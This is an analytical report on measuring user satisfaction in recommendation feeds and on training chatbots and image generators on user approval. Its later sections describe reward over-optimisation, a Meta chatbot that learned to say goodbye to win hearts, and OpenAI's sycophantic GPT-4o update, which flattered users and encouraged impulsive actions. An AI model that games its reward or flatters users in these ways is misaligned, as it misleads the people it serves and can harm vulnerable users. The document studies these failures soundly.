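Facebook tested survey predictions and user-level surveys. Outsiders know the results because Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave more than 1,300 internal documents to Congress and journalists in 2021. Gizmodo has published many of them, and the public can search them on FBarchive, a Harvard platform described in New America's *Meta's Missteps*. Most of the Facebook figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite come from FBarchive.

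In one example, views of misinformation fell 12% after Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts. The figure probably comes from a launch note called "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin (2022), in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe as announcing an experiment to rank political content higher if it was worth people's time. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how engagement or people's actual survey answers changed. The test is good evidence that the survey predictions reduced views of misinformation, but weaker evidence that people were happier with what replaced it. The words "Engagement-Based" also suggest that the predictions relied heavily on engagement signals. If so, they could have corrected the weights on those signals but not an error that the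 signals shared.

Facebook's model of predicted dislike offers a closer test of satisfaction. Compared with a control group, it raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%, answers that a post helped people understand political issues by 3.9%, and answers that a post led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. The model learned partly from people tapping the X on a post, so these gains are unlikely to come from learning the habits of people who answer surveys. The effects are also large, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report how long the test lasted or what happened to engagement.

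These measures can conflict with a company's other aims. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report that one of the leaked notes discusses trade-offs between showing content that is worth people's time and demoting content for other reasons.

Facebook's largest test of user-level surveys followed its 2018 overhaul of the News Feed, which promoted what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being, as The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from internal documents. The new measure still scored behaviour such as commenting, so it changed which engagement signals counted rather than replacing them. A spokeswoman said Facebook had tried it at several strengths on a subset of users in three tests before the launch, according to a CNN report on KVIA's website.

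Surveys after the change showed little improvement. In a 2018 comparison with a holdout, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. If that is a relative change, a starting share of 20% would have risen to 20.1%. A 2018 survey of 100,000 people compared the new ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. A 2019 internal document reported barely significant or non-significant results on whether people were satisfied with the feed, found it relevant or saw posts from people important to them. The change was one of the biggest Facebook ever made to its ranking, yet staff could hardly detect it in people's answers, which helps explain why they wrote in 2020 that such measures were too noisy for everyday product decisions.

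Questions about specific experiences were better at detecting the effects of product changes. Instagram found in 2020 that people who received its recent changes reported less severe bullying than a holdout group, although they reported bullying about as often. Hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works". Another suggested asking about a single visit, as a compromise between asking about one post and asking about a person's life.

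Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading the null results as proof that ranking has no effect on how people feel. Large and fairly long experiments have typically moved broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, but they change the feed of one person at a time, so they miss effects on the people who make the content. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the 2018 overhaul was holding back some of BuzzFeed's articles and videos. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but a survey of viewers could not have shown whether he was right.

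### How many answers a test needs

The number of answers required depends on the size of the difference. For a yes-or-no question, a standard rule of thumb is

answers per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of people who say yes and d is the difference that engineers want to detect. The 16 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real one. If about half of people say yes and the difference is half a percentage point, each group needs 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² = 160,000 answers. If only 2% of people respond, the platform has to ask each group 8 million questions.

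| Difference to detect | Answers per group | Questions per group at a 2% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 20,000 |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 2 million |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 | 8 million |
| 0.1 points | 4 million | 200 million |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many answers. A survey of 100,000 people, split evenly between two groups, can detect a difference of about 0.9 points, so Facebook's well-being survey could have missed one smaller than that.

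Inverse propensity weighting increases the number of answers a test needs. If it lost as much information as in the example of fans and casual viewers, a test would need about 250,000 answers per group to detect a difference of half a point, which would take more than 12 million questions. Several answers from one person are also less informative than the same number from different people.

The largest platforms can still collect enough survey answers. Assuming that each of Kuaishou's 300 million daily users watches 100 videos a day, 5.1% of its traffic is about 1.5 billion views a day. At the survey and response rates that Li and colleagues report, those views would produce up to 150,000 answers a day, enough to detect a difference of half a point in little more than a day and 0.2 points in a week. A service with 10 million daily users and the same habits would get about 5,000 answers a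 day from 5% of its traffic, and would need about a month to detect half a point. Sample size is therefore a good reason for small companies to avoid satisfaction tests, but it doesn't explain why the largest ones stop after a week.

Engineers could also learn more from each survey question by asking only about the views that a change affects. Suppose that a satisfaction term changes the choice of video for 5% of views, and that people are 10 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with the new choices. Across all views, satisfaction rises by half a point, which takes 8 million questions per group to detect. Surveying people only about the affected 5% takes 20,000 questions. To do this, the platform has to run both rankings for everyone in the test, show each group its own ranking, and ask about a video only where the two rankings disagree. Maystre and colleagues did something similar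 at Spotify when they compared listening among people for whom the old and new methods had picked different podcasts. The same surveys would give the breakdown that separates Company A from Company B.

Average results can also hide large effects on a few people. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Some platforms at the workshop often saw effects differ widely by country, age and how heavily people used the service, while others considered such differences rare. Diet videos that most viewers find harmless may badly affect someone with an eating disorder. A test for such effects would need the full number of answers from each group of interest.

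### The company papers of 2024 to 2026

Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence that survey models improve retention. Platforms told them that the result depended on the question's wording, the period covered, and whether the platform counted views or sessions. Company papers from 2024 to 2026 provide some of the missing evidence.

| System | Live test | Survey answers in the test | Engagement or return visits |
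|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's survey model | Includes long-term "reversal" tests of retention | Fewer objections | Retention very slightly up |
| Kuaishou's SAQRec | 7 days | Not reported | Watch time up |
| Meta's interest survey model for Reels | Length not given | Better ratings | Engagement up |
| Meta's intention-to-return model | 14 days | Not reported | Sessions very slightly up |
| Kuaishou's EASQ | 7 days | Better ratings | Watch time and retention up |
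| Kuaishou's uncertainty method | 7 days | Not reported | Watch time and retention up |

The survey answers improved wherever the companies reported them, and engagement or return visits rose in every test. This agreement between companies makes it unlikely that their earlier rankings were already showing people the most satisfying videos possible without reducing engagement. Some short-term engagement bias probably came from poor prediction, which a company can fix without losing watch time.

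The uniform results are still suspicious. If satisfaction models were demoting videos that people watch and then regret, some of the tests should have reduced engagement at first, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos did. Companies mostly publish papers about changes they launch. A satisfaction term that cut watch time by 0.5% in the first two weeks would normally not be launched or published, even if watch time would have recovered by the third month. The published record may therefore leave out the models that gave up the most immediate engagement.

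Publishing only significant results also exaggerates small gains. Bakhshi and colleagues measured a rise of 0.030% in sessions per user, with a margin of error of 0.026, so a rise smaller than about 0.026% would not have reached significance. If the true gain from some change were 0.010%, a test with the same margin would find a significant rise only about one time in nine, and those rises would average about 0.032%, more than three times the real gain. Meta's figure may be right, but it is also quite compatible with a true gain of 0.01%. Companies also have more chances to find a significant result if they choose afterwards between views and sessions, or between next-day and seven-day return.

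The leaked Facebook documents include weak results of a kind that the published papers may leave out. A major overhaul hardly moved satisfaction, a survey of well-being found nothing, and quality terms seemed to reduce activity after a month. The selection of documents may favor such results, because Haugen had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team and was trying to show that the company knew about harms. But no company has chosen to publish a comparable set of weak results about its satisfaction models.

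The Google team that used predicted satisfaction as a reward for its recommender came closest to meeting all the conditions. In a test that ran for more than a month, survey answers improved and unsatisfying engagement fell, but the team did not report retention.

The shorter tests suggest that satisfaction models improve what people say about videos in the first week or two. They don't show whether the gains last or extend to the videos people regret.

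### Checks from outside the companies

Outsiders can do a little of this work. In testimony published by MIT (2021), the witness warned that measuring the effects of ranking is difficult even with a company's own data, partly because users respond to changes in complex and often strategic ways. The witness advised policymakers to protect outside researchers who study these systems, and to give platforms clear ways to keep data and share it without compromising users' privacy.

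Browser extensions like the one in the Twitter audit let researchers compare two feeds at one moment, but following people for months is harder because many would drop out. ANT Lab, a research group at the University of Southern California, has proposed that platforms themselves support audits of the models that estimate how relevant an item is to a person. Its design aims to protect both participants and the company's business interests. Auditors could use this access to check whether a satisfaction model serves some groups of people worse than others, but not whether people were still happy with the new ranking a year later.

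Testing whether short-term engagement bias has fallen requires a holdout. In its 2025 report *Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, urged platforms to run long-term holdouts. Companies already know how, since many use them to judge their own teams. Meta also exempts a small share of rule-breaking posts from immediate enforcement to measure how well enforcement works. This holdout randomises posts instead of people, so it can't show how a ranking affects someone over a year.

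A holdout for satisfaction models would keep a random group of people on the ranking without the satisfaction term. Detecting a half-point difference would take roughly 8 million questions a year in the holdout and the same number in a comparison group. On a service with 300 million users, a 1% holdout would contain 3 million people, so each would get a question about once every four months. On a service with 30 million users, people in a 1% holdout would get one about every two weeks, which would annoy them and probably lower the response rate. A smaller company would do better with a larger holdout, or with questions only where the rankings disagree.

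A holdout keeps people on a feed that the company believes is worse, and Facebook's two-year test presumably exposed people to extra clickbait the whole time. This harm is real, but a company that has run only a two-week test doesn't yet know which feed is worse, and it can end the holdout early if the answers clearly diverge. A stronger objection is that the company could control the result by choosing the question, the definition of retention and when to publish. An outside body could set all three before the test begins and require publication whatever the outcome, much as Milli and colleagues registered their Twitter analysis in advance.

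Even a well-run holdout would miss how creators respond, for the same reason that the short live tests do. A platform could learn something about their response by launching the satisfaction term several months earlier in some countries than in others, choosing countries whose creators mostly serve local audiences, and surveying viewers in all of them throughout.

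## Training a generative model on its users' approval

When a feed changes how it ranks content, creators take weeks or months to adapt. A generative model both makes the content and chooses what to show, so when a company trains one to raise its users' predicted approval, the model adapts during training, sometimes within days. The company also loses a safeguard, because a feed can only show things that somebody has already made.

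Suppose a satisfaction model wrongly gives high scores to videos in which someone warmly thanks the viewer. A feed would show more of these videos, but only as many as creators had uploaded. A chatbot trained on the same scores could thank the user in every reply, more warmly than in any reply people had rated, as long as doing so kept raising its score. A reward model's predictions are least reliable for replies unlike the ones it learned from, and training can push the chatbot towards such replies.

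### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers call the result over-optimisation, when the score keeps going up while the quality it stands for levels off or drops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and used it to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against them, and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

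They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. To measure how far the model had moved, they used KL divergence, which is zero if it replies exactly as before and grows as it favours replies it would once rarely have given. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in true reward R followed

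best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the reward rises at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, best-of-n sampling gives:

| Distance d | Replies to choose from (n) | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
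| 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

A feed that picked one of 3,000 posts purely by predicted satisfaction would reach a distance of about 2.6 and could go further only with more candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. It also moves a greater distance for the same change in reward, so distances under the two methods aren't directly comparable.

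Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A common safeguard, which reduces the reward as the model moves further from its starting point, had about the same effect as stopping training early.

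Random error in the scores would not explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus normally distributed error, and both vary equally, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average. Optimizing for the score would then still improve the replies, but by only half as much as the scores rose. A fall requires a worse kind of error, such as a reward model that is systematically wrong about unusual replies.

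### What later work has added

The pattern does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as DPO, which train a model directly on preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

Collecting fresh ratings helps reduce over-optimisation. In simulations reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the problem shrank as researchers repeated the cycle of training a reward model and optimising against it, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

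More ratings help too, but surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the company allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more real gain and risks a loss. If the gain followed this formula exactly, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by about 22%. The formula fitted well in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but a large reward model again stood in for people, and the researchers selected among existing replies instead of training a new model.

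Of these studies, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the closest to generated entertainment. It trained a large language model to judge pairs of Reddit stories, counting the one with more votes as better. On new pairs, the model agreed with the votes 79% of the time. Its verdicts were used to train smaller judges, each of which was then used to train a writing model. Small judges that reasoned before giving a verdict matched the large judge more often than those that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the writing models trained with the reasoning judges reached lower peak ratings from the large judge than those trained with the judges that answered at once.

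The two kinds of judge also had different training, so the reasoning may not be the cause. When a different model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories, the difference nearly vanished (42 to 38). But even with a single judge, the version from partway through its training, which was right 79.2% of the time, trained a better writer than the final version, which was right 82.3% of the time. Choosing a satisfaction model by its accuracy on stored answers, the usual test, can therefore mean choosing the wrong one for training a generator.

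Raychev and colleagues also found that in one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a writing model began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories written for the same prompt can't detect this repetition, which appears only across prompts, but a reader who asks for a story every night would notice it within a week.

In most of these experiments, the model that supplied the labels also served as the ground truth. Better reward models and more data bring the scores closer to the ratings, but they don't correct ratings that differ from what people value. A thumbs-up or a heart on a reply is an engagement signal, and short-term engagement bias can affect it as it does a like on a feed. At Meta and OpenAI, the ratings rose as intended, and the problem was mainly what they measured.

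### Meta's training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built something close to a satisfaction model for Meta's AI chatbot. People can press and hold one of its messages to leave a heart. About 0.1% of messages get one, making hearts at least ten times as common as survey answers on Kuaishou or TikTok. But people choose when to leave a heart, as they do with likes on a feed.

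The researchers looked for a signal that correlated with long-term use by comparing people's first-day reactions with whether they were active on days 8 to 14. They adjusted for the number of first-day messages and the use of image generation.

| Ten-point rise in first-day rate of | Change in the odds of being active on days 8 to 14 |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs up | +5% |
| Thumbs down | −7% |

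If 30% of newcomers would otherwise be active in that period, 8% higher odds would raise that share to 31.6%. Ten points is a big difference when the average is 0.1%, although a person can reach it by hearting one reply out of ten. As with comments on a feed, the link may also reflect differences between people more than differences between replies.

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million messages, a tenth of which had hearts, along with up to ten turns of each conversation. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, which is like treating everyone who ignores a survey as dissatisfied. The model therefore learned when people use hearts as well as what they like. Its AUC was 0.85, but it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

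They then checked it against ten versions of the chatbot that the company had not trained on hearts. Each version's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart rate in its A/B test. This is far above the 0.2 that one platform reported for individual survey answers, partly because averaging over thousands of replies cancels much of the noise. The researchers concluded that the company could use the score, alongside checks on helpfulness and safety, to block releases that would lower the heart rate. They warned that signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

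Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot on this score combined with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (0.3), both trained on experts' judgements. They gave the hearts score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step the chatbot generated four replies to a prompt and learned from the best one. Each run took one to two days.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
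|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate in the A/B test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each group in the A/B test sent about a million prompts, so the baseline group left only about 1,000 hearts. The margin of error puts the 9.7% gain between 0.7% and 19%, and the 28% gain between 19% and 37%. The real margins are wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent and one person may send many. Even so, the 28% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

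The drawbacks are harder to judge. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has an arbitrary zero point, so a 16% fall has no clear meaning on its own. Some of the fall may also have occurred because training left less room for helpfulness, not because training on hearts made the replies worse. The rise in safety violations did not grow with the weight on hearts.

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also began saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, with closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, probably because people often leave one at the end of a conversation that went well, and the reward model learned to give goodbyes higher scores. The versions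 trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and when one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye over and over.

A model picks up the quirks of the signal it is trained on. Hearts cluster at the ends of conversations, so a chatbot trained on them learned to say goodbye, which a system trained on time spent would probably not have learned. Han and colleagues kept the weight on hearts low to limit this. At a weight of 0.1, the chatbot did not repeat itself, but "bye" was still nearly three times as common as before. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, which might stop the chatbot from saying goodbye when there is still a question to answer.

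They chose hearts because hearts are linked to retention, but they don't report whether retention rose in the test. The larger gain took the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if the link is causal, that would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%, which a test of this size could not have detected.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, a pattern called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and gave two explanations of what had happened.

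OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to excessive focus on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. OpenAI rates each reply with several reward signals and weights them, much as a ranking formula weights predictions. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

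Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) put more of the blame on approval. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and reported that OpenAI's teams had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all.

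Approval data can't be the whole explanation, though. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had been too sycophantic. It is also unclear from OpenAI's two accounts how new the thumbs signal was, since in the shorter one OpenAI describes thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of its training.

The update passed its tests before launch. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were also more likely to return to this version daily. Return visits are the usual corrective to short-term signals on a feed, but here they were also favorable, at least for the length of the test.

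People who talked to the model noticed problems before launch. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate people and prolong the conversation, and three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that the company trusted the metrics and launched the model, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

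Users complained about the update immediately, even though the test group had liked it. One likely reason is that people rate replies one at a time, and flattery that is pleasant in a single reply becomes grating with repetition. Complaints also come from the most vocal users, who may not be typical.

As with feeds, the test's averages would have hidden serious effects on a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, based on conversations sampled after it replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Their reporting doesn't establish how much training on approval contributed to these crises.

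OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy that its rival Anthropic had developed in 2022. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

In May 2026 the blogger Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationship support was also one of the areas where Meta's training on hearts worked best. The quoted passage does not link Claude's behaviour to users' ratings, so the cause may be different.

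### What OpenAI says it aims for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says more directly, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The table separates the company's statements from the questions they leave open.

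| Signal | What OpenAI has stated | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down | It rewarded them in the April 2025 update and later "changed how we use feedback" | Whether they still affect training, and how much |
| Time spent | It does not optimise for it | Whether other signals favour longer conversations |
| Return visits | It pays attention to daily, weekly and monthly returns | Whether they affect training or only launch decisions |
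| Long-term satisfaction | It planned to weight it heavily | How it measures it |
| Trust | An advertising pilot had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" | Whether these come from surveys or behaviour |

The statement about trust in OpenAI's March 2026 update shows that the company tracks more than approval, though in this case for a decision about advertisements.

Return visits matter to the business. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as signs of growth. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

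It does not follow that OpenAI trains its models to bring people back, but a company can optimise for return visits without including them in a reward. If it tests five versions of a model and launches the one people return to most, it is doing best-of-n sampling with n = 5. This optimises less strongly than reinforcement learning, but the effect accumulates if each update starts from the version chosen last time.

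Some people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, as OpenAI argues, but heavy use can also be a bad sign. In research by OpenAI and MIT, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may lead people to use it more, or heavy use may make them lonelier. In either case, returning often doesn't show that the last conversation helped.

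OpenAI could close most of the gaps in the table by following the example of X, which has published its ranking weights. It could publish a list of the signals that enter its training and launch decisions, with a rough weight for each, and say which come from asking people.

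## Designing a satisfaction survey for generated images, music and stories

Meta trained its chatbot on heart reactions and OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on thumbs ratings, and users chose when to give them. A service that generates images, music or stories could instead survey a random sample of its users, as YouTube and Kuaishou do for videos, and train a reward model on the answers. Most of the survey method would carry over, but the service would lack the information that feeds get from other viewers of the same item.

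### What carries over from video feeds

Random sampling works as well for generated outputs as for videos. The service has a record of everything it produces, so it can pick outputs at random to ask about instead of waiting for people to press a button. Inverse propensity weighting also works, because how often someone uses the service and how many surveys they have answered should help predict whether they will answer the next one.

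Wording matters at least as much, because familiar questions can mean something different when people are generating content. A viewer asked "Was this worth your time?" can compare 30 seconds of watching with another use of that time. Someone who spent 20 minutes rewriting a prompt might say "no" because the image is bad, because the software was hard to steer, or because a stock photo would have been good enough, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

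Drafts cause a similar problem. Suppose a person making a poster generates 15 images and keeps one. If a survey asked about each image, it would record one "yes" and 14 "no" answers, or about 7% satisfaction, although the person got the poster they wanted. The service could instead ask about the whole request ("Did you get an image you could use?"), but that answer would be harder to train on because it would not apply to any one image.

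Generation differs most from recommendation in how missing survey answers can be predicted. A feed's satisfaction model can learn from the likes, shares and skips of earlier viewers of the same video, and Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues found an item's identity especially useful. A new image has no earlier viewers, so its identity gives the model no useful information. The model has to rely on the image, the prompt and the person's own history. Spotify faced the same problem with new podcasts but could wait for listening data, whereas many generated images never get a second viewer.

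A service that generates content can also make two versions of the same item for comparison, which a feed can't do with a creator's video. An image service, for example, can produce two images from the same prompt, one from the old model and one from the new, and ask the same person about both without saying which is which. Differences in topic, mood and taste then largely cancel out.

Questions about single outputs can't detect repetition across outputs, such as the shared opening line in the stories that Raychev and colleagues examined. A service therefore also needs to survey users occasionally about its outputs as a whole, with a question such as "Are the stories you get here too alike?"

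### Makers and audiences

On a video feed, the person who answers the survey is nearly always a viewer, but on an image service it is often the person who wrote the prompt. Makers compare the image with what they had in mind, while an audience usually doesn't know what the maker asked for. Either might therefore like the same image more than the other does. For example, a dramatic sunset that leaves out half of the prompt might please an audience and annoy its maker.

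Existing data mixes the judgments of makers, who wrote the prompt, with those of audiences, who didn't. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on 1.17 million comparisons between images. Most came from paid annotators, who judged images for prompts that other people had written. The rest came from Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images per prompt, and show which one the user picked. The reward model gives each image a single score, so it can't represent an image that makers like and audiences don't.

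TikTok's survey model suggests a remedy, since it has a separate head for each answer the company wants to predict. An image service could likewise have one head for makers and another for audiences, and use whichever suits the occasion. A private bedtime story has only the maker's family as its audience, while an illustration in a public gallery has thousands of other viewers, so the ordinary methods for feeds apply to it.

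### What image reward models learn from

Most image reward models learn from choices between two images made for the same prompt, according to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026). The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the S-shaped function used in Meta's intention-to-return model. The formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A if A scores 2 and B scores 1, and also if A scores −3 and B scores −4. Choices between pairs therefore don't show whether either image was any good. A survey question such as "Is this image worth keeping?" does, because people can say "no" to both.

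The method of collecting these choices also removes differences in taste. Ma and colleagues accepted only annotators who agreed with a panel of 20 artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and the researchers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. They present high agreement as a sign of quality, which is reasonable for spotting flaws such as a hand with six fingers. But if half of people love a style and the other half hate it, a satisfaction model should learn which people love it, and this procedure discards the pairs it could learn that from.

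*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent effort. It used about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people vote between images from unnamed models. The researchers trained two strong image generators, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4, on different combinations of rewards. Gemini, a Google model, then compared images from the trained and original versions. The table shows how often Gemini preferred the trained version, so 50% means no improvement.

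| Reward used in training | FLUX.2 | Ideogram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7% | 26.6% |
| Votes, plus a checklist of what the prompt asked for | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| The same, plus a penalty for unrequested additions when the prompt is strict | 64.2% | 55.3% |

These figures come from the best version saved during each run, so even at its best, training on votes alone barely improved one generator and made the other worse. On FLUX.2 the reward kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell, which is the over-optimisation described in the previous section.

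Ban and colleagues also reviewed 205 failures of their best early FLUX.2 version by hand. Some images contained unrequested garbled text, and others drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They built detectors for both faults and used them as vetoes, so a fault cancels any positive reward from the votes but passing earns nothing extra. Rewarding images for passing the detectors worked much worse (52.6% against 63.5%), presumably because it gave the generator another score to optimize.

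They then put the models on Arena for live, blind voting. The trained FLUX.2 rated 69 points above the original, which by the standard formula means it would win about 60% of direct contests. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, which means a win rate of about 53%. These votes by real people support the method, but they are the same kind of immediate vote that the reward model learned from, so they don't show whether anyone still liked the images a week later.

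Other recent systems use even less human feedback. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) trains its reward model on the assumption that a real photograph is better than an image from a fine-tuned model, which is better than one from the model before fine-tuning. *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, to score 1 or 0 for whether an image meets a written criterion. *Read It Back* (2026) takes its reward from an existing model without any human preference labels. None of these systems uses delayed answers or survey questions about satisfaction.

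No one appears to have published a live test of an image, music, video or story generator trained on survey answers or return visits. The closest is Meta's test of hearts, a reaction that people volunteered while using a text chatbot.

### How stable a rating of an image is

A delayed question is useful only if people's later answers differ from their first ones in a consistent way. Some of the difference will be noise. *Beautiful secrets* (2022), which explores whether taste in images could replace a password, reviews several experiments in which people rated the same images twice. The two ratings correlated at 0.67 on average for abstract images and 0.71 for real-world ones. In another experiment, the median correlation was 0.60, but individuals ranged from −0.09 to 0.90, so some people's second ratings were almost unrelated to their first. Participants in that experiment saw each image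 for half a second in one round and ten seconds in the other, which probably lowered the median.

*How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* found relatively little consistency in preferences over two weeks at any age, although consistency was well above chance and highest among younger adults. The paper recommends caution about studies that collect ratings only once.

These results help estimate how much of the variation in survey answers is noise, a question left open earlier. If two ratings correlate at 0.7 and the noise is equally large both times, about 70% of the variation reflects a stable judgement and 30% is noise. Even a model that predicted the stable judgement perfectly would then correlate at only about 0.84, the square root of 0.7, with a single rating. A model that correlated at 0.2 with a single rating would correlate at about 0.24 with the stable judgement.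 Laboratory ratings of pictures may be steadier than quick taps in an app, so app surveys could contain more noise than this.

A service can measure how noisy its ratings are by repeating some questions. In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of image ratings, each person rated about 650 works and saw 12 in each category twice. But repetition can change the answer. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, ratings tend to fall in studies where people judge the same picture repeatedly, but people tend to like a picture more in studies where they see it several times before judging it. A survey that asks the same person about the same image twice may therefore cause some of the decline it records.

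### Music after one play and after ten

People often play a song many times, and their liking for it changes as they do. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) summarises Robert Bornstein's meta-analysis of 81 articles, which included 268 curves showing how people's ratings of something changed with repeated exposure. The typical curve was an upside-down U, with liking rising as the thing became familiar and then falling as people tired of it. *Repetition and Aesthetic Judgment in Post-tonal Music for Large Ensemble and Orchestra* cites a later review of music psychology that also supports this pattern.

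Liking for music can peak late or not at all. In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017), people listened to 40 pieces 28 times each over about four weeks, and their liking rose steadily throughout, for simple and complex pieces alike. However, *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports that on a streaming service, the chance that people listen to songs from new albums rises and then falls over repeated exposures, while for classic rock it falls from the start, perhaps because most listeners already know the songs.

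The results may not conflict. Participants in the experiment heard music the researchers chose and rated how much they liked it, while streaming listeners choose for themselves and may stop playing a song they still like. Four weeks may also have been too short to reach the peak.

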